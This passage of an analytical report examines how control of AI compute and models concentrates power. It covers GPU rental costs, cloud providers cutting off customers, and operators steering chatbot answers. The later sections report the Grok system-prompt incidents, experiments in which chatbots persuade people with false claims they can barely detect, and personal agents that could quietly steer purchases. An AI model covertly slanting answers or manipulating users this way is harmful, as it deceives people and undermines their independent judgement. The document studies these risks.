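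The cost of Microsoft's minimum is easy to work out. In August, the B200, a Blackwell chip, rented for roughly $5.50 to $5.80 an hour, according to Digital Citizen's *Nvidia A100 H100 and B200 rental prices rise*. At the lower price,

1,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $5.50 ≈ $48 million a year.

A 30% deposit would come to about $14.5 million, which can be far more than a small company needs to spend in total. Hindustan Times describes a start-up backed by the investment firm Y Combinator that wanted 120 GPUs for a two-month training run and couldn't find a suitable contract. At $5.50 an hour per GPU, that run would have cost just under $1 million, about a fiftieth of Microsoft's minimum.

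Even $48 million for 1,000 B200s wouldn't give a newcomer nearly enough compute to build a frontier model. A B200 is a little more than twice as fast as an H100, so 1,000 of them equal perhaps 2,300 H100s, or roughly 0.1% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The minimum mostly keeps out companies that want to train specialised models, adapt existing ones or run their own service.

The best-funded labs ran short of computing capacity too. OpenAI closed Sora, its video app, partly to free chips for other products. Anthropic's service for developers was down for almost 23 hours in the 90 days to 8 April, an availability of 98.95%. The usual standard among cloud companies, 99.99%, would allow 13 minutes. But large labs have options that start-ups lack. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity from Elon Musk's SpaceX, even though Musk competes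 with Anthropic and had often criticised it in public.

### Start-ups, universities and poorer countries

A start-up that signs a long contract for GPUs commits to paying for them based on a guess about future demand. If it reserves too many, it can go bankrupt, and if it reserves too few, it has to turn customers away. Some start-ups sign with providers that have poor security or equipment because no other provider will take them. Even a signed deal can fall through. Arcee, which develops open models, had secured both money and computing capacity from one partner, but lost the deal when the partner's data centre was delayed.

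Some investors now supply start-ups with GPUs. In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz was building a stock of more than 20,000 GPUs to rent to start-ups in exchange for shares, according to Observer's *VC Firms Are Stocking Up on Nvidia A.I. Chips to Win Deals* (2024). The video company Luma AI chose the firm as an investor largely because of these GPUs. Y Combinator opened a cluster for its own start-ups in July 2026. These schemes help the founders who get in, but a venture capitalist's opinion of a company can decide whether it gets chips at all, and the founders may have to give up part of the company for them.

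Universities can't pay for compute with shares. Eight H100s at $2.74 an hour each cost about $190,000 a year, a large part of many research grants, and eight GPUs are far too few to study the internals of a frontier model. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that researchers without industrial-scale compute can work on small models but may be unable to reproduce or challenge what companies claim about their largest ones. Free cloud credits ease the problem, but they make researchers dependent on the firms they should be checking.

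Survey evidence on academic access to computing is thin. For a 2024 paper, *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal and colleagues asked 50 academics at 35 institutions about their computing resources. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction at three or less out of five, but the sample is small, and unhappy researchers may have been more likely to respond. *$100K or 100 Days* also reports that a model with a billion weights, which originally took 64 GPUs three days to train, could be trained on four GPUs in 18 days. A university group can therefore build a small language model if it is willing to wait, but waiting longer would not let it build a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2,800 times as many weights.

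Chips sell in dollars at roughly the same price everywhere, so they are harder for poorer countries to afford. One RTX PRO 6000 at $16,000 costs more than five times India's annual GDP per person. The head of CloudPe, an Indian cloud company, expects GPU rents in India to rise by 15% to 20% over the next 12 to 18 months. He has a commercial reason to say so, since he says his company bought its chips before prices went up. But small cloud providers do have less bargaining power than the hyperscalers, which secure chips and memory years ahead, and many poorer countries have only small providers.

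### Using a model gets cheaper

The falling price of using AI is the best evidence against a pessimistic view. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the price of reaching a given score on standard tests was falling by a factor of five to ten a year. At that rate, performance that cost $1 would cost 10 to 20 cents a year later. Epoch AI had earlier found even faster falls on some tasks.

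Market data support the same conclusion. The average price of a million tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models, fell from $0.77 in January 2025 to $0.14 in September 2026, according to its head of insights (Walker, in *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*). The average fell both because prices dropped and because customers moved to cheaper models, so it doesn't measure the price of a fixed level of quality. It does show that cheap models were good enough for a great deal of work. Weekly use rose from half a trillion tokens to 164 trillion over the period, so weekly spending grew about sixtyfold even though the average price fell by about four-fifths.

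Using models is getting cheaper even though GPUs are getting more expensive. In November 2026 the average price of model use fell 39% while GPU rents rose, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). This is mainly because developers have made models smaller and run them more efficiently, so a GPU can produce many more answers per hour. If rents go up by 60% and each chip produces three times as many tokens, the cost of a token still falls by almost half. Competition also lowers prices, because about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens go to open-weight models, and several companies usually offer the same one.

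Capable models can therefore become easier to use even as fewer people are able to build them. A teacher in Nairobi can, for very little money, use a better model today than any company could have offered her in 2023. But her chance of helping to build the best current model has shrunk, because the leading labs' spending on compute keeps multiplying. Access to the few dozen rented GPUs needed to adapt an open-weight model falls between these two, and the contract minimums most affect people working at that scale.

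In the argument about democracy, falling prices are a strong answer to the worry that ordinary people will lack capable AI. They are a much weaker answer to the worry that a few companies will decide how everybody's AI behaves, because using a model gives a person its abilities without any say over its behaviour. Cheap access might even make that second problem worse by bringing more people to the same few models. OpenRouter's figures give some reassurance, since its customers can choose among hundreds of models. But most of those customers are developers who shop around, and people who open ChatGPT on their phones generally don't.

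Shortages can also restrict how much people use models. In the spring of 2026, GitHub, Anthropic and the coding company Windsurf all introduced or tightened usage limits for their customers.

### Do most business GPUs sit idle?

Exame also reported a claim by the software company Cast AI that 95% of the GPU capacity thousands of organisations had set aside was idle. If this were true of GPUs in general, the shortage would be largely due to hoarding, and the world could in principle do 20 times as much with the chips it has.

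Cast AI sells software that reduces waste in cloud computing, so it benefits from reporting high waste. Its claim covers business users, and there is no reason to think it applies to the big labs, which were closing products and buying capacity from rivals because they were short of chips. The figure is also hard to reconcile with what businesses were paying. A company that rents an H100 for $2.74 an hour and uses it 5% of the time pays about $55 for each hour of useful work, and most companies would eventually notice that expense.

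The claim probably has some basis. SemiAnalysis found customers keeping on-demand GPUs because they feared they wouldn't get them back, and Hindustan Times reports that some companies sign for more capacity than they need. Microsoft's rule against idle chips also suggests that some of its customers leave them idle. Such hoarding makes a shortage worse, but the shortage could end abruptly if companies stopped worrying about supply and released their chips at the same time. Without a broader measurement, the 95% figure is best treated as a sales claim.

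### Market power or excess demand?

When demand jumps and supply can't keep up, prices rise even in a market with many small sellers. High prices therefore don't prove that any seller has market power, which economists define as the ability to keep prices above the competitive level.

Most of the evidence on GPU rental points to excess demand rather than monopoly. The hyperscalers' share of AI compute grew between early 2024 and the end of 2025, yet the one-year rental price of an H100 fell by about a third. Rents should not have fallen if concentrated ownership were enough to keep them high. Sellers also compete when they have chips to spare. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reports that in November 2026 SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, after Anthropic reportedly declined to renew a lease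 on some 50,000 other chips. Musk has said that Anthropic will probably keep renting from him. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* discusses a claim by John Arnold, a member of Meta's board, that compute for immediate use costs more than compute for later delivery. This would mean that buyers expect the scarcity to pass, which they would have no reason to expect under a secure monopoly.

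Large buyers get much better prices. Ornn's spot price for a B200 was $8.77 an hour on 20 October, while Tunguz calculates in *How Large is the AI Circle?* that SpaceX's big customers were paying an implied $5.27. Some of this gap is an ordinary discount for size and commitment, because a customer who signs for years lowers the owner's risk of having idle machines. But a small competitor renting at the spot price still pays about two-thirds more.

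The case for market power is stronger further up the supply chain. Nvidia reported gross margins above 70% in both its 2025 and 2026 financial years, even though H100 rental prices were falling for most of that time. These margins, like TSMC's, suggest a lack of close rivals. Even if the rental market is fairly competitive, customers can therefore still pay more because chip suppliers face little competition.

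The shortage matters for political power, whatever its cause. When customers are queuing, an owner can turn one away without losing money, because the next in line will take the chips. Earlier in 2026 Amodei called Meta's chief AI officer to ask for computing capacity, and after some debate Meta decided against supplying it for the time being. In a glut, refusing would have left Meta with idle machines, and Anthropic would have had plenty of other sellers. The owners' freedom to choose among customers depends on the market, but the three-year and five-year contracts they sign during a shortage will still be in force after it ends.

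## What can a company that controls compute or a model do to those who depend on it?

An owner of scarce chips can refuse a new customer. Once a customer depends on it, the owner can also end the service, set rules for its use, monitor that use, buy shares in the customer or sell a competing product. Companies have done all of these things, to customers as different as a social network and a military intelligence unit.

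The argument's third premise combines power over who may use capable models with power over how those models behave. A cloud company that only rents out chips has the first power but not the second.

### Which company holds which power

A chip maker such as Nvidia loses most of its power over a customer after a sale, because delivered chips keep working even if Nvidia disapproves of their owner. A cloud company keeps the machines in its own buildings and can cut off a customer's access at any time.

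| Power | Chip maker | Cloud company | Developer of a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or end service | Can refuse new orders, but chips already sold keep working | Yes | Yes |
| Favour some customers | Decides who gets scarce chips first | Decides who gets scarce capacity, and at what discount | Decides who gets low prices and early access |
| Set terms of use | Mostly through software licences | Yes | Yes |
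| Observe usage | Sees orders | Sees how much computing and storage each customer uses | Can see questions and answers, within the limits of its contracts |
| Take shares in customers | Yes | Yes | Yes, though less often |
| Favour its own products | Only where it also sells computing or models | Yes | Yes |
| Withhold the strongest version | Can choose who gets its newest chips | Can reserve its best machines | Yes |
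| Change a model's answers | No | Only if it runs a copy of the model itself | Yes |

When a cloud company also runs a developer's model for its own customers, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models on Azure, it can add its own filters, so its role partly overlaps with the developer's.

Microsoft also has a licence to OpenAI's technology. The terms published in October 2025 give it rights to the model weights and the code for adapting them (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft could presumably use these to build an assistant that behaved differently from ChatGPT, but it would still have no control over ChatGPT's answers.

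### Ending a service

In January 2021, Amazon removed Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. Parler wasn't an AI company, but it depended on rented computers, as many AI companies do. The removal is unusually well documented because Parler sued and a judge examined the contract.

The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) describes how Amazon suspended Parler's account. Amazon gave notice on 9 January, three days after supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol, and Parler went offline as scheduled at the end of the following day. Amazon said that Parler had no effective way of removing posts that encouraged violence and that it posed "a very real risk to public safety". Parler, which claimed 15 million accounts, admitted to a backlog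 of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence.

The contract gave Parler 30 days to fix any breach, as Parler argued, but the next clause let Amazon end the agreement immediately if it had the right to suspend Parler's account, and any breach by Parler gave it that right. Amazon's rules also banned "otherwise objectionable" content, which leaves much to Amazon's judgement. Parler also accused Amazon of conspiring with Twitter, but it had no evidence of an agreement, and Amazon didn't host Twitter's feed. Parler made no free-speech claim, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies.

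Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore Parler's hosting. Her ruling was preliminary and left the wider lawsuit open, but she rejected the idea that the public interest favoured making Amazon host such material, as Legal IT Insider's *Judge denies Parler’s request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services* reports. At the time, Parler had only a bare-bones site on a Russian-owned service, according to Rosenblatt (2021), *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*. It returned properly the following month with another hosting company.

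In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the storage and AI services used by an Israeli military unit. The Guardian had reported on 6 August that the unit was using Azure to store data from mass surveillance of phone calls in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would review the allegations, and said that its standard terms prohibited such use.

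In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had searched its own accounts, emails and messages and had not opened the unit's files. The reviewers found evidence of Azure storage in the Netherlands and use of AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's story. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued. Smith said the company had discussed the decision with the Israeli defence ministry, but he named no outside body the ministry could appeal to.

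Microsoft's decision may have had little practical effect. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud next.

On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end access to its models for Cursor, a coding tool that offers programmers a choice of models (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026). SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the start-up behind Cursor the same month, according to the Reuters journalists Shah and Kalia (2026).

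OpenAI said that it couldn't trust SpaceX to obey its terms. After Musk bought Twitter, it had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the final date, which gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. Parler had got less than two days. But OpenAI refused to supply Cursor with any future models, including its forthcoming flagship, Astra.

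OpenAI also had a commercial motive. SpaceX had bought Cursor partly to compete with coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, according to Fortune (2026). The market research firm IDC judged in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex. Distrust of Musk and a wish to hurt a competitor would both have led OpenAI to withdraw, so it's hard to tell how much each mattered. Programmers could still use OpenAI's models inside Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts, and SpaceX was already training a model with Cursor. SpaceX could go to court, but it would have to explain why OpenAI could not use a cancellation clause that Cursor had signed.

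### Watching customers and competing with them

Contracts between cloud companies and AI developers are mostly secret. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over agreements and internal documents. The resulting FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers only three partnerships, omits many names and figures, and takes no position on whether anyone broke the law. It is therefore better evidence of what a cloud company can do than of how often it happens.

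A cloud company that is also a developer's partner can learn a lot about that developer. One could see how many customers its partner had and received weekly updates on its revenue. One document describes a partnership as a crystal ball that showed, years ahead, what computing equipment AI would need. At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. A cloud company learns less about an ordinary customer. In the Israeli case, Microsoft could tell from its own records how much storage the unit used, but it relied on journalists to learn what the unit stored there.

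Microsoft, Amazon and Google develop their own models and sell them in the same online catalogues as other developers' models. They can see which models customers choose. At least one of them uses this information in business decisions, and it could also help them decide what to imitate. One cloud company noted that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it.

Cloud companies also favour their partners. Some discounts for partner developers were much larger than some advertised discounts, although Google advertised about 56% off some GPU services for a three-year commitment. The staff couldn't say whether other large customers got similar deals in private. One cloud company complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of its scarce GPUs, and that this encouraged hoarding. Microsoft went further in 2020 by building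 a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use, which Microsoft ranked among the five most powerful publicly known.

The most worrying possibility is that a cloud company would withhold compute from rival developers to protect its partner or its own models. FTC staff warned that the partnerships might encourage this but reported no case of a company doing it deliberately. Start-ups did go without GPUs in 2023, mostly because of a general shortage.

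### Keeping the strongest model back

A developer can also restrict its best model to people it chooses. Anthropic gave only limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In September, Axios reported that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use Astra's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI had classified Astra as the first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework.

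There is a serious reason for such limits, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws can help criminals as well as the people who fix them. But any company the developer leaves out has little basis for an appeal, because nobody promised it the model, whereas Parler at least had a contract to point to. The chosen testers get an advantage that others cannot buy, and the developer keeps the unrestricted version for itself.

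Cloud partners can sometimes prevent a developer from reserving its best model for its own customers. In at least one of the partnerships the FTC studied, the developer effectively could not release a new model before it was available on its partner's cloud, or offer substantially better models through its own service than through the partner's. This requirement protects the cloud company and its customers, but it wouldn't force a developer to release a model it had decided to withhold from everyone.

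### Buying shares in customers

By January 2025, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion, according to press reports and company statements that FTC staff collected. The developers had in turn promised to spend billions on their investors' cloud services.

FTC staff use the term "circular spending" for deals in which a cloud company invests in an AI developer and the developer spends the money on that company's cloud. In 2023, for example, Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years, the same amount as Amazon's first investment in it. Amazon would get the money back as cloud revenue, though only part of it would be profit, and would keep its shares in Anthropic. If a developer collapsed, its investor would still have the hardware. One cloud company wrote in an internal document that it could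 resell the capacity or use it itself.

These investments don't necessarily bring control. Amazon and Google reportedly hold shares in Anthropic without voting rights, and Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024. But at least one contract gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions, and some allowed it to be consulted. A developer also has good reason to listen to an investor from which it will soon need more money and chips.

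OpenAI has since loosened its ties to Microsoft, which became its exclusive cloud provider in 2019. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts. Microsoft then held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud, though they would still normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology became non-exclusive and runs through 2032. According to Index.vn (2026), OpenAI's chief revenue officer had complained in a memo that month that the partnership limited the company's reach among business customers.

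Amazon benefited from the change. It had agreed in February to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with AWS. Amazon then invested another $5 billion in Anthropic, with up to $20 billion more to follow (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years, according to Amazon.

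If Amazon pays everything it has offered, it will have invested $33 billion in Anthropic, about a third of what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. It will also own part of both leading independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The end of Microsoft's exclusivity gave OpenAI more choice of suppliers, but it also gave one of the largest owners of compute a financial interest in two competitors.

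### What restrains these powers

How much a contract protects a customer depends on its wording. Cursor got eleven weeks to adapt because its agreement required OpenAI to give notice, but the agreement also allowed OpenAI to end the deal. Very large customers can negotiate better terms. Small ones usually accept the provider's standard contract, which may require 30 days' notice in one clause and remove that requirement in the next.

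Competition law can forbid a company to exclude rivals, but a customer needs evidence, and much of it is in the provider's files. Judge Rothstein found Parler's claim against Amazon too weak before Parler had a chance to demand documents from the company. Even a successful lawsuit may come too late for a small company. Rothstein accepted that being driven out of business can count as irreparable harm, but Parler weakened its case by admitting that money could make up for much of the damage.

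Concern for its reputation restrains a company from cutting off a popular customer for no good reason, because doing so would frighten its other customers. But in the Parler and Israeli cases, public pressure pushed the companies towards a cut-off. Amazon acted within days of a deadly riot. Microsoft acted after investigations by the Associated Press and the Guardian, and after protests by employees, a dozen of whom had been fired or arrested, The New Arab reports. Reputation therefore gives companies a reason to drop unpopular customers, which is uncomfortable for a democracy because its free-speech rules exist largely to protect unpopular speakers.

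A provider's power over a customer probably depends most on how hard it is for the customer to move elsewhere. Unit 8200 was apparently able to move its data within days. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. Amazon's software for its Trainium chips ties developers to those chips, much as CUDA ties developers to Nvidia's. A frontier developer would also have to find hundreds of thousands of spare chips, which may not exist during a shortage. The most advanced AI companies can therefore find it harder to move than an ordinary website would.

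### Does using several clouds protect a developer?

Anthropic has tried to avoid relying on a single supplier. It rents computing power from Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX. Claw Times, summarising a list Anthropic published, adds a $30 billion partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia and a $50 billion data-centre project with the smaller company Fluidstack.

Having several suppliers gives Anthropic only partial protection, because a single supplier can provide a large share of its compute. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. That is roughly 42% of the 1.19 million that Epoch later estimated Anthropic was using. If Amazon had switched off the site, Anthropic would have had to close services or slow its research, even if every other supplier had kept providing compute. New contracts have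 probably made Anthropic less dependent on the Indiana site, but Amazon remains one of its largest suppliers.

Amazon has strong reasons not to do this. It would lose a customer that had promised it $100 billion, lower the value of its own shares, and alarm every other developer on its cloud. This mutual dependence is a better safeguard than anything in Parler's contract.

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX depends on a less stable relationship. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. That is more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025. The deal affected ordinary users straight away, because Anthropic used the new capacity to double some usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool.

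Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" earlier in the year, but SpaceX later agreed to give the company access to compute. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes him as saying that he had spent time with Anthropic's team and "no one set off my evil detector". He added that Claude would probably be good as long as Anthropic's people examined themselves critically. SpaceX had also moved its own training to Colossus 2, which left the older site available. That is probably enough to explain the deal, but Musk also spoke as though a rival's access to compute depended on his opinion of its character.

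These deals show both competition and mutual dependence. Suppliers compete so hard for Anthropic's money that one rents compute to it even though the supplier's owner had denounced Anthropic. But the same few companies act as suppliers, investors and rivals. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Even Meta, which owns millions of H100-equivalents, has signed contracts to rent more from Google and CoreWeave.

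Mutual dependence protects companies that are too valuable to lose, but not a start-up renting 50 GPUs, whose departure would matter little to any cloud company. It could also make the large companies reluctant to challenge one another, though nobody has shown that they have acted together against outsiders.

### From one customer to a whole society

The documented cases show that these companies have power over particular customers. Amazon took a network with millions of accounts offline in under two days, and Microsoft disabled services that part of an army was using. The premise also includes power over how models behave. Model developers hold most of that power, and these cases provide no evidence about it.

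Power over a whole society would require much more, because customers who lose one provider usually find another. Parler found a new host, Unit 8200 moved its data out before Microsoft acted, and Cursor's users could still reach OpenAI's models through their own accounts. A single company could block a whole society's access only if no other provider could replace it. Otherwise, several providers would have to refuse the same people at about the same time.

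Large providers might all cut off the same customer without conspiring. Apple and Google removed Parler's app from their stores in the same few days that Amazon suspended its account, and similar public pressure on all three is enough to explain it. Parler was a small company with few allies among large ones, yet it was back online within about five weeks. An AI developer that lost Amazon, Google and Microsoft together would have far more trouble finding a replacement, but no frontier developer is known to have faced that.

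## Could whoever controls the models steer what people believe and choose?

A company that runs an AI assistant can change what the assistant tells people without denying anyone access. In experiments, chatbots instructed to persuade have moved political opinions by several percentage points in a single conversation, though most of the effect fades within months. Nobody has shown that a company has secretly shifted the views of a whole population this way.

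### Where an operator can shape an answer

The operator of an assistant is the company that runs the service people talk to. Often it also developed the model, so it can intervene at every stage, starting with the text the model learns from. A developer decides which websites and books to include and how much weight to give them. Leaving out one side's newspapers would slant the model, but only crudely, and correcting the slant could take another expensive training run. Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can measure a slant in the answers but can't trace it to the data.

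Fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, gives more precise control. People or other models grade sample answers, and the software adjusts the weights to make answers like the highly graded ones more likely. If a developer told its graders to mark down criticism of some policy, the model would criticise that policy less, and nobody could find the reason by inspecting the weights. Researchers can at least compare the raw and fine-tuned versions of an open-weight model. Potter and colleagues did this in *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), an earlier study of 18 models. All of them favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump in simulated votes, and the lean was stronger after fine-tuning.

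The quickest method is to edit the system prompt, the instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation. An edit takes minutes and can affect every user at once. A business that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model can also write these instructions, although it can't alter the original training. Users can sometimes get a model to repeat its instructions, and they tend to notice abrupt changes in its answers. But they would be much less likely to notice an instruction to mention the costs of climate policy before the benefits.

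Many assistants also search the web before they answer. Software picks and ranks the pages, and the model summarizes the top few. The user may see links to those pages but not to the ones the software left out. According to InfoCom's *Ο BEREC εντοπίζει κινδύνους για το ανοιχτό διαδίκτυο από την AI* (2026), BEREC, the body of EU telecoms regulators, warns in a draft report that AI answers may focus attention on relatively few sources. Sine (2026), in *Don't Let AI Become the Internet's Gatekeeper*, writes that licensing agreements with AI firms sometimes help news outlets appear prominently in answers. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells web addresses and hosting, so his employer benefits if people keep visiting websites.

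An AI agent gives its operator another way to steer users' choices, because it acts on their behalf. When an agent books a hotel, the user sees the booking but perhaps not the alternatives. Researchers could check for steering by giving several agents the same task and comparing the results, but few customers would bother to do this.

Outsiders can therefore often detect that a model's answers are slanted, but they can rarely determine why. They may miss even the slant if the operator gives different users different answers. An assistant that slanted its answers only for undecided voters in one region would look neutral to a researcher using a new account elsewhere.

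### What happened when xAI changed Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly to posts on Elon Musk's social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began answering posts about unrelated subjects, including baseball, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, and users noticed within hours. Musk had accused South African politicians of promoting such a genocide.

The next day xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's standing instructions, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The company said the edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of its policies, but didn't name the person responsible. It promised to publish the instructions, review changes more strictly and monitor the answers around the clock.

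Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Users again noticed almost immediately, and xAI deleted posts and restricted Grok's replies the same day. In an apology on 12 July, xAI traced the behaviour to a change it had made late on 7 July, which was active for about 16 hours. The change had restored old instructions for Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which were extremist. xAI said the underlying model was not the cause.

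These incidents leave little doubt that an operator can change political answers on a large platform overnight. xAI says someone made the May change without permission, so the danger isn't limited to a company's owner. Both changes were discovered quickly, but they produced bizarre answers in public, where anyone could share screenshots. Most people use assistants in private, where a mild slant would give them no reason to take a screenshot, so a subtler change might not be found as quickly.

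### How much a conversation changes people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. The researchers assigned 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the model argued for it, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. When the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could, opinions moved by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Telling it to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

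The results weaken the case that persuasive power depends on compute. Ten times as much training compute increased the persuasive effect by only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different fine-tuning, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would persuade best. Choosing replies this way raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight version of Llama from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with one of the GPT-4o versions. A campaign can therefore get a persuasive model without a huge data centre. OpenAI's advantage over such a campaign is mostly that around a billion people already talk to its product.

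The experiments also gave little support to the fear that AI will use personal data to exploit each person's weaknesses. Tailoring arguments to the participant added less than half a point on average.

Opinions about famous politicians are harder to change than opinions on policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned more than 2,000 Americans to chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*). *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles found shifts of around 10 points among opposition voters. Lin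 and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia press release, 2025). That might have made them more resistant than people exposed to a hidden slant, or more willing to engage with the arguments. The chatbots were also less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*), even though they were instructed to stay truthful, so an operator can spread a political slant without intending to.

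Unlike these two studies, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers randomly assigned participants to chat by text with an AI, a human persuader or a chatbot discussing something neutral, and didn't tell them whether their partner was human. The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinions on British policy, and how many points further the AI moved them.

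| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but the AI still won. It normally sent almost 300 words in under a second. Its lead disappeared when the researchers made it write about 50 words at a time and wait about 90 seconds before replying.

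The AI made around 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell them apart. The share of false claims in a conversation had a correlation of 0.05 with participants' feeling that their partner had lied, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

In the last experiment, with 2,888 people, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers asked participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. The money was real, but the amount was small, and people might be far more careful with a vote.

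The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people who answered the political questions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The researchers could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders or any effect on giving.

An earlier study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), comes closer to testing hidden steering. It asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested text favouring one side. They were about twice as likely to argue that side as people without an assistant, and their opinions in a survey afterwards shifted the same way, though by less. Most of them didn't notice the assistant's slant. The model is old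 and many people have no firm view on the topic, but the study resembles how people usually use AI, because participants came to write something, not to hear an argument.

### When the agent makes the choice

The central worry in *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a November 2026 report from the Open Markets Institute, is that an operator doesn't need to persuade anyone if its software makes the decision. Since mid-2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all released personal agents that can shop, send messages and make bookings. Colville (2026), who co-wrote the report, expects each company to try to make its agent the single interface through which people do nearly everything online (*The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*). A dominant agent would then decide what people buy, who they buy it from and which news reaches them.

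The argument depends on people finding it hard to switch providers. The other co-author, von Thun (2026), writes in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that switching between chatbots is easy, but that an agent is much harder to replace once it knows its user's habits and has access to their bank, calendar and email. Large companies can also build agents into products people already have, as Google does with Android and Meta with WhatsApp. If users had few alternatives, an operator could charge shops high commissions or favour advertisers, and users would struggle to tell whose interests the agent was serving. Colville adds that control over access to essential services could be used for political coercion.

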